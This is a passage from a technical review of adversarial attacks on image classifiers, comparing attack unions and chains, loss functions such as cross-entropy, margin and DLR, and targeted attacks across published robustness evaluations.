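| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

The full suite left the three ordinary models with 67.8%, 58.6% and 58.1% accuracy, if every image without a successful attack counts as correct. On these models, targeted APGD raised the attack success rate by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and the last two attacks in the suite together raised it by at most 0.1. On the masked model, Square alone raised it by almost 11 points.

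These figures measure what each attack adds when AutoAttack runs them in its fixed order. Melis and colleagues didn't run targeted APGD by itself. It might break every image that the cross-entropy version breaks, and then the union would be no better than its best member. The table does show that the cross-entropy version can't replace the union.

### One attack against a hundred

Measuring how close a single attack comes to a union requires running many attacks separately and pooling their results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each capped at 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows about 1,000 steps of PGD. For each image, it recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, which gives the accuracy under the union at every perturbation budget.

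Their score compares an attack with that union. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy. Let a be its accuracy under the attack, averaged over all budgets from zero up to the one at which the union breaks every image, and let a* be the same average for the union. The score is

(ρ − a) / (ρ − a*)

An attack that always matches the union scores 100%.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack was targeted APGD, with an average score of 97.6% on five CIFAR-10 models and 99.2% on four ImageNet models. The formula can be rearranged to give the gap in accuracy:

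a − a* = (1 − score) × (ρ − a*)

Since ρ − a* can't exceed 1, accuracy under the best single attack averaged at most 2.4 points above accuracy under the union on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.8 points above it on ImageNet. If ρ is 90% and a* is 30%, a score of 97.6% means a gap of 1.4 points. The gap at any one budget could be larger or smaller.

The comparison also favours the union because the cap on passes applied to each attack separately. The CIFAR-10 union pooled 33 ℓ∞ implementations, so it could use up to 33 times as many passes as a single attack. There was more room for improvement under the ℓ2 norm, where the best attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 92.9%.

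Choosing a good implementation mattered far more than combining attacks. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 97% under the ℓ∞ norm, while the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different loss functions by default. On CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9% and Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ∞ attack scored 62.5%, perhaps partly because the cap was far below the number of steps Carlini-Wagner normally takes. A union of weak attacks like these could easily do worse than one well-implemented APGD.

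The best single attack can also change with the model. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) split well-known attacks into components and recombined them in every possible way. They used four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms and four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable. This gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The study tests whether a familiar attack is already the best available, but it doesn't test chains or unions, because each of the 576 is a single attack.

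No attack was best at every budget. On an undefended MNIST model, the best recombination needed half the ℓ2 budget of Carlini-Wagner to push accuracy below 1%. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best one needed only 8% less budget than APGD. The comparison favors these recombinations because Sheatsley and colleagues picked them after seeing the results of 192 attacks for each norm.

The rankings also changed after adversarial training. The ten best attacks on the ordinary MNIST model under an ℓ2 budget had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained model. An attack that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on a different one, which is another reason to run several.

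### Larger gains without a common budget

Mao and colleagues report their largest drop on a task of telling birds from bicycles. Two defences kept nearly 100% accuracy when image corruptions, rotations and SPSA were each run alone, but chains of these attacks found by search brought it close to zero. One chain adds fog twice and then runs SPSA with ε = 16/255. The result shows a weakness in the defences, but it doesn't show that chaining helps within a fixed budget, because the changes to the image have no common limit.

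The same problem affects *DASH*, a method presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, run ten attacks at every stage, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They take a weighted average of the resulting images and pass it to the next stage. An optimiser learns the weights by minimising

1.3 · p_y(x′) + (1 − SSIM(x, x′))

where SSIM is a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

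Averaging the images from several attacks, unlike taking the union of the attacks, can do worse than the best single attack. On one CIFAR-100 model, a single stage of DASH succeeded on 72.9% of images, while Carlini-Wagner alone succeeded on all of them. If one attack has moved an image just across the decision boundary, averaging it with less successful images can move it back.

With two stages, the success rate on the same model rose to 100%. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to escaping poor local optima. A simpler explanation is that two stages can change the image more than one. Each ℓ∞ attack has an ε of 7/255, but only the SSIM penalty limits the total change across stages. SSIM fell from 98.5 to 94.6 on a 100-point scale.

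The rival attacks didn't all use the same budget either, because Nafi and colleagues tried various settings for them and reported the best results. AutoAttack succeeded on 78% of images for one robust CIFAR-10 model, compared with 32% to 42% for the three ordinary models that Melis and colleagues tested at 8/255, so it probably used a much larger ε on the robust model.

Even so, without any image processing before classification, the full three-stage version of DASH barely outperformed Carlini-Wagner, the best of its component attacks. On two CIFAR-10 models, DASH succeeded on 99.80% and 98.93% of images, and Carlini-Wagner alone succeeded on 99.80% and 98.90%.

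DASH had a large advantage only when a defence such as JPEG compression processed the image first. On the first of those models, its success rate, averaged over tests with and without such defences, was 99.6%, against 78.7% for Carlini-Wagner. Nafi and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, which requires no margin past the decision boundary, so a little processing can undo its changes. DASH's loss keeps pushing p_y down after the model misclassifies the image, and the supplement to *DASH* shows the learned weights moving away from Carlini-Wagner during training. Carlini-Wagner with a large κ would also push images further past the boundary, so it would be a better baseline.

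In the supplement, a pool of three attacks (PGD, PGD-like FGSM with momentum, and Carlini-Wagner) had an average success rate of 98.2%, while a pool of nine had 95.4%. The larger pool changed the images slightly less, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but adding attacks didn't guarantee more successes.

### A large gain under equal budgets

Benchaira and Cherif (2026), in *SA-FGSM*, gave every attack the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and report that their chain succeeded on 83.6% of images on average, against 51.9% for a group of gradient-based attacks. The chain begins with simulated annealing, a random search that adds noise to the image, keeps changes that improve a score, and occasionally accepts one that worsens it to avoid getting stuck. After 20 to 81 trials, the chain takes one full FGSM step.

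Leaving one-step FGSM out of the baseline average wouldn't close the gap. On a defended CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the fastest version of SA-FGSM succeeded on 85.8% of images, compared with 35.1% for 100 steps of PGD and 35.0% for APGD. Benchaira and Cherif tuned only their own attack and didn't compare it with AutoAttack or any margin-loss attack. Those omissions are also unlikely to explain a 50-point difference, since the full AutoAttack added at most 3.6 points to APGD on the ordinary robust models in tests by Melis and colleagues.

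Two details suggest a mistake in the evaluation. As printed, the search maximises the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so it would favour noise that makes the model more confident in the right answer. This could be a misprint, but the version with the longest search also did worse than the version with the shortest on all four combinations of model and dataset, which is hard to explain if the search finds good starting points.

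The final step is probably weak too. In the standard version, the noise initially has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times ε, so clipping leaves most pixels exactly ε above or below their original values. The FGSM step leaves a pixel there if the gradient points the same way as the noise, and otherwise returns it to its original value.

About half of FGSM's change therefore remains, and the ℓ2 length of that half should be a little over 1.74/√2, or 1.23. Benchaira and Cherif report lengths of about 1.35, which is consistent with this. On a nearly linear model, half of FGSM's change should do about half as much damage as FGSM, but on the WideResNet they report a success rate of 84.7% for this version and 30.9% for FGSM.

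Both classifiers are available through RobustBench, so an independent run beside AutoAttack could test the result quickly.

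## Does mixing loss functions inside one attack help?

Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss partway through PGD usually makes the attack stronger. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, it lowers accuracy about one percentage point more than using the better loss alone for the same number of steps. Using a weighted sum of the two losses brings almost no benefit.

### How cross-entropy stalls

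If a two-class model gives the correct class a logit of 20 and the other class a logit of 0, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰), or about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores this probability as exactly 1.

Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy as

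∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇Z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇Zᵢ

After rounding, 1 − p_y is zero, so the gradient no longer pushes the correct class's logit down. If the model computes p_y from a single output, the whole gradient is zero and PGD stops. A model with two outputs still has a small gradient, because single precision can store the other class's probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in 16-bit arithmetic that probability also rounds to zero. The margin loss keeps its full gradient in all of these cases.

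Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the model's predictions, but it made PGD much more effective. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that, with 100 steps of PGD, the defence kept 79.1% accuracy under cross-entropy and 40.1% under the margin loss.

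Yu and colleagues also work out how much to rescale the logits. Let Δ be the gap between the two largest logits, and multiply every logit by c = t/Δ. The useful part of the gradient, which closes that gap, then has the weight

g(t) = c (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability after rescaling. Their upper bound on the relative error is inversely proportional to g(t), so the best t is the one that maximises it. A small t makes c small, while a large t makes 1 − p_y vanish. With two classes, the maximum is at t ≈ 1.28. Rescaling the logits from 20 and 0 to 1.28 and 0 raises g from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.014, about seven million times as much.

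With more classes, the best t depends on all the logits, so their attack recalculates it at every step. The formula also changes once the attack has succeeded, and again for targeted attacks. The bound assumes a fixed rounding error, 2⁻²³ in single precision. This is appropriate for the subtraction 1 − p_y but overestimates the error for small numbers that the computer stores accurately.

### Each loss can choose the wrong direction

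Cross-entropy would be unreliable even with exact arithmetic. Its gradient can also be written as Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ(∇Zᵢ − ∇Z_y), a weighted sum of the directions toward all the wrong classes. When those directions conflict, the gradient points somewhere between them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a linear example with three classes, an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 and an image at (0, −1). Maximising cross-entropy moves the image straight up by 0.8, and the model still classifies it correctly, but maximising the margin moves it the same distance diagonally and causes an error.

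The margin loss has the opposite weakness, since it follows only the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate this with another linear classifier:

Z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂,  Z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂,  Z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

At the point (−0.45, −0.8), the logits are 0.105 for the correct class 1, −0.442 for class 2 and −0.488 for class 3. Class 2 has the higher logit of the two wrong classes, but the boundary with class 3 is closer, at a distance of 0.50 compared with 0.72 for class 2. Antoniou and colleagues give the ℓ2 budget as 0.4, which must be a mistake, because no attack could then reach either boundary.

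With a budget of 0.6, the example works as described. PGD with the margin loss moves toward class 2 and gets stuck at the edge of the budget, with class 1 still ahead by 0.09. One large step with cross-entropy, which takes both wrong classes into account, brings class 3 within about 0.01 of class 1. Class 3 is then the wrong class closest to class 1, so a margin-loss step from there crosses the boundary.

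### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein's alternative to both losses is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses in its targeted form. The untargeted version is

DLR = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Like the targeted version, it stays the same when a model multiplies every logit by a positive number, because the factor cancels between the top and the bottom.

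The DLR loss needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit, so it can't be used to attack a classifier that distinguishes only the digits 0 and 1. Using the second-largest logit instead would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving no gradient to follow.

The DLR loss's immunity to rescaling matters less than it might seem for PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying the margin loss by a positive constant doesn't change that sign unless the numbers overflow or underflow. In Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 models, the average accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. With ordinary PGD plus momentum, the margin and DLR losses both gave about 50.4%. DLR was the safer choice on individual models, where the margin loss was up to 21% worse and never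 more than 5% better.

### Switching losses partway through

Antoniou and colleagues tested switching losses partway through an attack on 25 adversarially trained models: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. They ran PGD for 100 steps of ε/4 from the clean image, without restarts. The mixed-loss attacks divided those steps equally between their losses, so each loss in a pair got 50 steps, and the second stage started from the first stage's last image.

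Switching losses during an attack lowered accuracy more than running the better of the two losses alone for all 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, the extra drop averaged 1.05 percentage points when switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss, and 1.39 when switching from cross-entropy to DLR. The corresponding drops were about 0.8 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and 2.1 and 2.3 on ImageNet.

DLR alone was weaker than the margin loss alone on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, so its pair was compared with a weaker baseline, and the 1.39 doesn't show that DLR is the better loss to pair with. Accuracy under the two switching attacks differed by only 0.03 points on average. Switching from the margin loss to DLR hardly changed accuracy, presumably because the two losses are so similar.

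Antoniou and colleagues also combined cross-entropy and the margin loss in other ways. The table below shows how each combination's results differ from those of the better single loss, averaged over the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Every attack uses 100 steps in total.

| Attack | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, then margin | −1.05 points |
| Margin, then cross-entropy | −0.65 points |
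| Union of two separate 50-step runs | −0.77 points |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.25 | +0.24 points |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.75 | +0.02 points |

The union achieves almost three quarters of the gain from switching, so most of the benefit comes from trying both losses. Starting the second stage where the first one stopped adds only about 0.3 points. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss beat the union on every model, while switching in the reverse order did worse than the union on every model.

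The weighted sums did no better on average than the better single loss. Antoniou and colleagues define γ as the weight on cross-entropy, but accuracy with γ = 0.75 was usually closer to the margin-loss result, so the two weights may be labelled the wrong way round. The sums may have done poorly because a fixed sum is still a single loss, and PGD can get stuck on it as on any other. If the attack instead switches losses partway through, PGD may be able to move on from a point where the first loss had stopped rising.

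The distance PGD moves at each step fits this explanation. On three models, the steps shrank as PGD kept using one loss and lengthened abruptly when it switched to another. But longer steps don't necessarily make the attack stronger, so the accuracies are better evidence that switching helps.

### Raising several losses at once

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) also maximises several losses at once, but without fixed weights. For a single image, it maximises a smoothed minimum of the losses, which gives the most weight to whichever loss is lowest. It can also optimise several images together, so that different images raise different losses.

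When the single-image version combined cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, it did worse than APGD with cross-entropy alone on all four models tested. On one CIFAR-10 model, the combined attack produced an error rate of 31.2%, compared with 31.4% for APGD. This may be because the attack uses a smoothed minimum of the losses. Cross-entropy is never smaller than the margin loss on the same image, so an exact minimum would never select it, and the smoothed minimum gives it less weight.

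Replacing those losses with three found by an automated search raised the error rate on the same model to 33.5%. Across 12 CIFAR-10 models, a version with eight losses came within about 0.2 points, on average, of a union of eight separate APGD attacks, although it optimised one image instead of eight. Joint optimisation can therefore work well with suitable losses. Guo and colleagues don't give the error rates for the searched losses individually, so some or all of the improvement could come from better losses rather than from mixing them.

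### Which models gain least

In the tests by Antoniou and colleagues, switching losses helped least where one loss was already much stronger than the other. On the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gain, 0.43 points, accuracy was 56.0% under cross-entropy and 51.9% under the margin loss. On the model with the largest gain, 2.06 points, accuracy was 47.1% under cross-entropy and 46.6% under the margin loss.

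The union of two attacks counts an image as broken if either attack breaks it. If the margin loss is far stronger, cross-entropy will probably add few images to the union. If the two losses are about equally strong, they may be breaking different images. An evaluator can therefore run each loss separately to get a rough idea of whether switching between them is worthwhile.

Mixing loss functions gained little over attacks that already change their objective as they run. The margin decomposition attack first optimises one of the two logits in the margin loss, then the whole loss. A three-stage attack using cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR beat margin decomposition on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models when both used the same schedule of step sizes, but only by an average of 0.15 points on those 13.

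### Hybrid APGD and the order of the losses

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) switch losses much earlier. APGD calculates a starting gradient before its main loop, averaging it over several passes in case the model has random components. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for this gradient and untargeted DLR for everything after it.

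Cross-entropy therefore seems to determine only the first step, but under the ℓ∞ norm that step is large. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which moves each pixel to the edge of its allowed range. Variant A is thus close to running FGSM and then APGD with DLR. Anyone reimplementing it has to be careful where APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because cross-entropy and DLR values aren't comparable. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't describe how they handle this.

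Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR stage. At each one, it takes the tenth most likely class as t and maximises

(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎))

While the model's prediction is right, Z₍₁₎ is the same logit as Z_y, so lowering it shrinks the denominator proportionally more than the numerator. The steps therefore lower the logit of the correct class, even though Z_y has a plus sign, along with that of the unlikely class t, and raise those of the third- and fourth-ranked classes. The attack switches to ordinary DLR at the first large jump in the share of images whose tenth-ranked class stays the same from one step to the next.

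The table shows accuracy after 100 steps on five adversarially trained WideResNets, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Variant B reverses the order, using DLR first and cross-entropy in the main loop. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes as targets, one at a time.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Variant B | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
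| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 72.88% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

(SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.)

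Across all 12 combinations of model and norm, Variant A+ lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points more than DLR alone. The gains were smallest in the three tests under the ℓ2 norm, at up to about 0.3 points. Accuracy under Variant A+ was within 0.2 points of accuracy under targeted APGD on every model except the SVHN one, where the gap was 0.7 points. A single untargeted attack can therefore come close to a set of targeted attacks that needs much more computation. Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't test the margin loss or a union of the cross-entropy and DLR runs, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from switching.

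Variant B did worse than DLR alone on all eight models it was tested on. This is not very surprising, because nearly all of its steps use cross-entropy, the weaker loss on those models. Antoniou and colleagues divided the steps equally, which makes their experiment a fairer test of order, and starting with cross-entropy was better there too.

The three-class example suggests why. Cross-entropy depends on every wrong class, which helps the attack find a promising one, and the margin loss then concentrates on that class. The last loss also matters if the attack returns only its final image, because finishing with cross-entropy could turn a misclassified image back into a correctly classified one. Running both orders and saving every success would show how much of the difference comes from losing successes in this way.

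### One repaired loss may do as well

Yu and colleagues' rescaled cross-entropy is a strong alternative to mixing losses. Five of their CIFAR-10 models also appear in Antoniou and colleagues' study, and both groups attacked them for 100 steps with the same shrinking step size. On four of the five, the rescaled loss reduced accuracy further than the three-loss switching attack did, but by at most 0.11 points. Yu and colleagues also used momentum, which may have helped slightly.

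On these five models, rescaling lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points compared with ordinary cross-entropy. Rounding errors probably don't explain the whole drop, because adversarially trained models are seldom confident enough to make the gradient vanish. Rescaling also changes how the attack treats the wrong classes. It shrinks the logits when the correct class is far ahead, which spreads the gradient over more classes, and enlarges them when the gap is small, which concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring wrong class. It may therefore have an effect similar to switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss.

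Mixing losses doesn't help if they all fail against the same defence. GAMA-PGD starts with a margin loss plus a term that rewards changes in the model's output, and gradually removes the extra term. Against the neural level sets defence, it left accuracy at 79.7%. That was no better than cross-entropy, and the ordinary margin loss brought accuracy almost 40 points lower.

The line between one loss and several is also partly a matter of notation. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin loss is itself a sum of untargeted and targeted cross-entropy terms:

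−log p_y + log p_t = Z_t − Z_y

where t is the leading wrong class. Their own loss, p_t − p_y, combines the gradients of the same two terms but weights them by p_y and p_t, so the mixture changes as the attack proceeds. They report that it outperformed earlier single attacks on leading CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet defences. It isn't immune to vanishing gradients, though. With logits of 20 and 0, its slope is only about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

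Image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, gives another reason to adjust a loss during the attack. According to *TsallisPGD* (2026), the summed cross-entropy gives too much weight to pixels whose correct class already has a low probability, while pixels the model classifies confidently barely change. The paper again uses a single loss, with a setting that controls which pixels contribute most to the gradient.

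### Guidance from a second model

The guided projected gradient attack (G-PGA) adds information that neither cross-entropy nor the margin loss contains. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, designed it for defences that mask their gradients. It runs the image through the model under attack, f, and a second model, h, whose gradients are usable. It then maximises the sum of two terms:

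- **A rescaled cross-entropy.** The attack multiplies f's logits by h's, class by class, and divides by the length of f's logit vector before computing the loss.
- **A directional term.** This rewards making f's output on the altered image resemble h's output on that image, and differ from f's output on the clean one.

They compared G-PGA with PGD on five CIFAR-10 defences, with perturbations limited to 8/255. All five defences were trained with label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower value. Mask-AT is a deliberately flawed defence they built to produce gradient masking.

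| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | PGD, margin loss, 100 steps | G-PGA, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| AvMix | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| Mask-AT | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |

G-PGA lowered accuracy by about a point or less more than the margin loss did on the first two defences, which have usable gradients, and by 13 to 35 points more on the other three. The guidance is therefore mainly useful for detecting gradient masking, and it requires a suitable second model. Naseer and colleagues got the best results from one trained with a mild form of TRADES. An ordinary undefended model also worked, but more slowly.

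Some of the large drops in accuracy did not require a second model. On Feature Scattering, the minimum-norm attack FAB alone reduced accuracy to 40.8%, about the same as G-PGA. On the CIFAR-100 version of that defence, switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR achieved nearly all of the reduction, lowering accuracy from 44.8% to 3.0%. Adding G-PGA's guidance to the DLR attack lowered it further, to 0.7%.

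## Does combining help when the attacker wants one particular wrong class?

Combining attacks seems to help a targeted attack only slightly, though few studies have tested it. In the one direct comparison, a chain of attacks found by search had a targeted success rate 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points higher than PGD's. Choosing a loss function suited to targeted attacks has produced gains at least as large, without extra steps.

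### Why one class is harder to reach

An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the region that the model assigns to the correct class, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region of one particular wrong class. Those two regions may not border each other. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of how to recover the correct labels of attacked images, illustrates a case in which other classes' regions lie between them.

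Suppose a perfect attack could move an image into k of the nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem within the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if k is at least 1. A targeted attack succeeds with probability k/9 if the target is random, and succeeds on the hardest target only if k is 9. If k were 2 for every image, the success rate would be 100% for untargeted attacks, 22% for random targets and 0% for the hardest targets. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the targets were chosen.

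### Easiest, random and hardest targets

Carlini and Wagner's original experiments show how much the choice of wrong class matters. They attacked every wrong class for each image and recorded the results for the easiest, the hardest and one chosen at random. The table gives the mean size of the successful changes on CIFAR-10, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
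|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ2 | 0.17 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.51 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ∞ | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

The hardest target class needed an ℓ2 change three times as large as the easiest one did. On ImageNet, the ratio was about seven. The true ratio is probably higher, because Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of the 1,000 classes.

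FGSM nearly always reached the easiest target class but almost never the hardest. A larger budget wouldn't have helped, since the experiment already searched over ε for each image. A single long, straight step can miss the target class's region or pass through it.

The basic iterative method already succeeded 100% of the time here, so adding FGSM couldn't have raised the success rate. Pairing the iterative method with the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack might have produced smaller changes to the images, because the iterative method did better on the easiest targets and Carlini-Wagner did better on the others. Calculating how much smaller would require the distances for each image.

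A later study, *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Bezirganyan and Sergoyan, 2022), also found FGSM weak, this time on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. At its best ℓ∞ budget, FGSM reached the target 55% of the time, while PGD and APGD always did. FGSM still caused slightly more errors than PGD (91.5% against 90.2%), probably because the study used all ten classes as targets, including the correct one. An attack that always reaches its target would then cause errors in only 90% of runs, so FGSM's higher error rate doesn't mean it is the stronger attack.

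The newest comparison finds a moderate gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers for three image collections at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They ran PGD with an ε so large that the projection had no effect, stopped at the first success, and recorded the mean squared error that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of images.

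Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones on average, and 3.0 to 6.5 times for the hardest target class. Because this error grows with the square of the ℓ2 length, the targeted changes to the input were about 1.5 to 2 times as long as the untargeted ones on average, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest class. The gap may be slightly exaggerated, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one.

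On two of the collections, the average ratio was clearly lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest. On the third, it first fell, then rose to its highest value at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest numerical fluctuations as the reason. But they attacked whichever model was most robust at each resolution, and the last rise coincides with a change of model. They didn't test combined attacks.

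### Targeted and multi-targeted attacks

Multi-targeted attacks, such as MultiTargeted and AutoAttack's targeted APGD, are untargeted despite their name, because any error in any run counts as a success. An attacker who wants the model to output "airplane" can use only the run aimed at that class, and succeeds only if the model outputs "airplane".

The loss functions in these attacks suit the easier goal of causing any misclassification. MultiTargeted's loss, Z_t − Z_y, compares the target's logit only with that of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, the target 6 and a third class 7. The model outputs the third class, so a multi-targeted attack has succeeded but a targeted attack has failed. The DLR loss in targeted APGD has the same problem because its numerator is the same difference.

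Aiming at one wrong class doesn't always help an untargeted attack. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports tests of two black-box attacks, SimBA and Square, on adversarially trained ImageNet models. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square on 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between versions that committed to one wrong class and versions that didn't. The tests used only 50 images, so they could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but nearly the same set of images resisted every version.

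### The direct test of a chain

Mao and colleagues searched for targeted chains against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They removed MultiTargeted from the pool because it doesn't work as a targeted attack, and used PGD as the baseline.

| Model | PGD | Searched chain | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 10.29% | 10.45% | 0.16 points | 1.6% |
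| TRADES | 7.39% | 7.54% | 0.15 points | 2.0% |
| AdvPT | 6.34% | 6.59% | 0.25 points | 3.9% |

(AdvPT is a model that starts from pre-trained weights.)

These figures are almost certainly success rates, although the appendix's table labels them "target attack accuracy". The appendix's text says that the chain improves the success rate. If the figures were accuracies after the attack, a targeted attack would have left the first model with 10% accuracy, when the best untargeted chain left it with 49%. The chain would also have been weaker than PGD on all three models.

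The order of the models also fits this reading. AdvPT kept the highest accuracy of the three under the untargeted chain (54.8%) and has the lowest targeted rate.

Mao and colleagues don't say how they chose the targets. If they chose randomly, a success rate of 10.45% means that the attack could move an image into 0.94 of the nine wrong classes on average. Only about 51% of images could be moved into any wrong class, so the average for those images is 1.9 classes. The figure is 1.4 for TRADES and 1.3 for AdvPT. On models like these, most images near a boundary are probably near only one or two other classes, so a targeted attack has few chances to succeed.

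The gains amount to 15 to 25 images if the test used the full 10,000. All three differences are in the same direction, which is mild evidence of a real effect, but extra computation could explain the gains. The chains take 250 or 300 steps, and the appendix doesn't give the number of steps or restarts for the targeted baseline.

Each chain starts with 100 steps of PGD with momentum and continues with ordinary PGD or more of the momentum version. None includes FGSM or Carlini-Wagner, although both were in the pool. Combining these two versions of PGD hardly helped in the untargeted tests either. The small targeted gain is therefore weak evidence of how well a more varied chain would work, although the search didn't find a better one.

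Mao and colleagues also conclude that methods without a random start are better suited to targeted attacks, but their evidence is weak. They describe a random start for ordinary PGD but not for the momentum version, and every chain they found includes at least one stage of ordinary PGD.

### Which loss suits a targeted attack?

All the stages in these chains use cross-entropy, whereas the best untargeted chain on CIFAR-10 used only margin losses. One possible reason is that targeted cross-entropy doesn't stall when the model is confident in the correct class. Its gradient pushes the target's logit up with weight 1 − p_t, which is then close to 1, whereas the untargeted weight, 1 − p_y, is close to 0. (The targeted gradient can still fail if the software rounds p_t to zero before taking its logarithm.)

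This removes a handicap of cross-entropy but doesn't make it the best choice. Once MultiTargeted was removed, the fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner attack was the only one in the pool with an explicit margin loss, so the search had few alternatives. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) compared losses directly in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, running targeted APGD for 100 steps with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. The margin loss was the strongest of the three on six of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and also on ImageNet.

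A poorly chosen loss lowers an attack's success rate more when the target class is harder to reach. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner tested an attack whose loss was a margin between class probabilities. It succeeded on 80% of images for the easiest target class, 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest. With the same margin between logits, the attack succeeded every time.

### The minimal-difference loss

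Even with logits, the margin loss has a weakness in targeted attacks because it compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class. When the attack lowers that class's score, another can take its place. Lin and colleagues show a failed attack toward class 7 in which classes 8 and 9 alternated as the highest-scoring class throughout 40 steps. On one model, for 226 of 512 images, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times at one or more of the budgets they tried.

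Their minimal-difference loss pushes down every class that is ahead of the target:

MD = Σᵢ max(0, Zᵢ + δ − Z_t)

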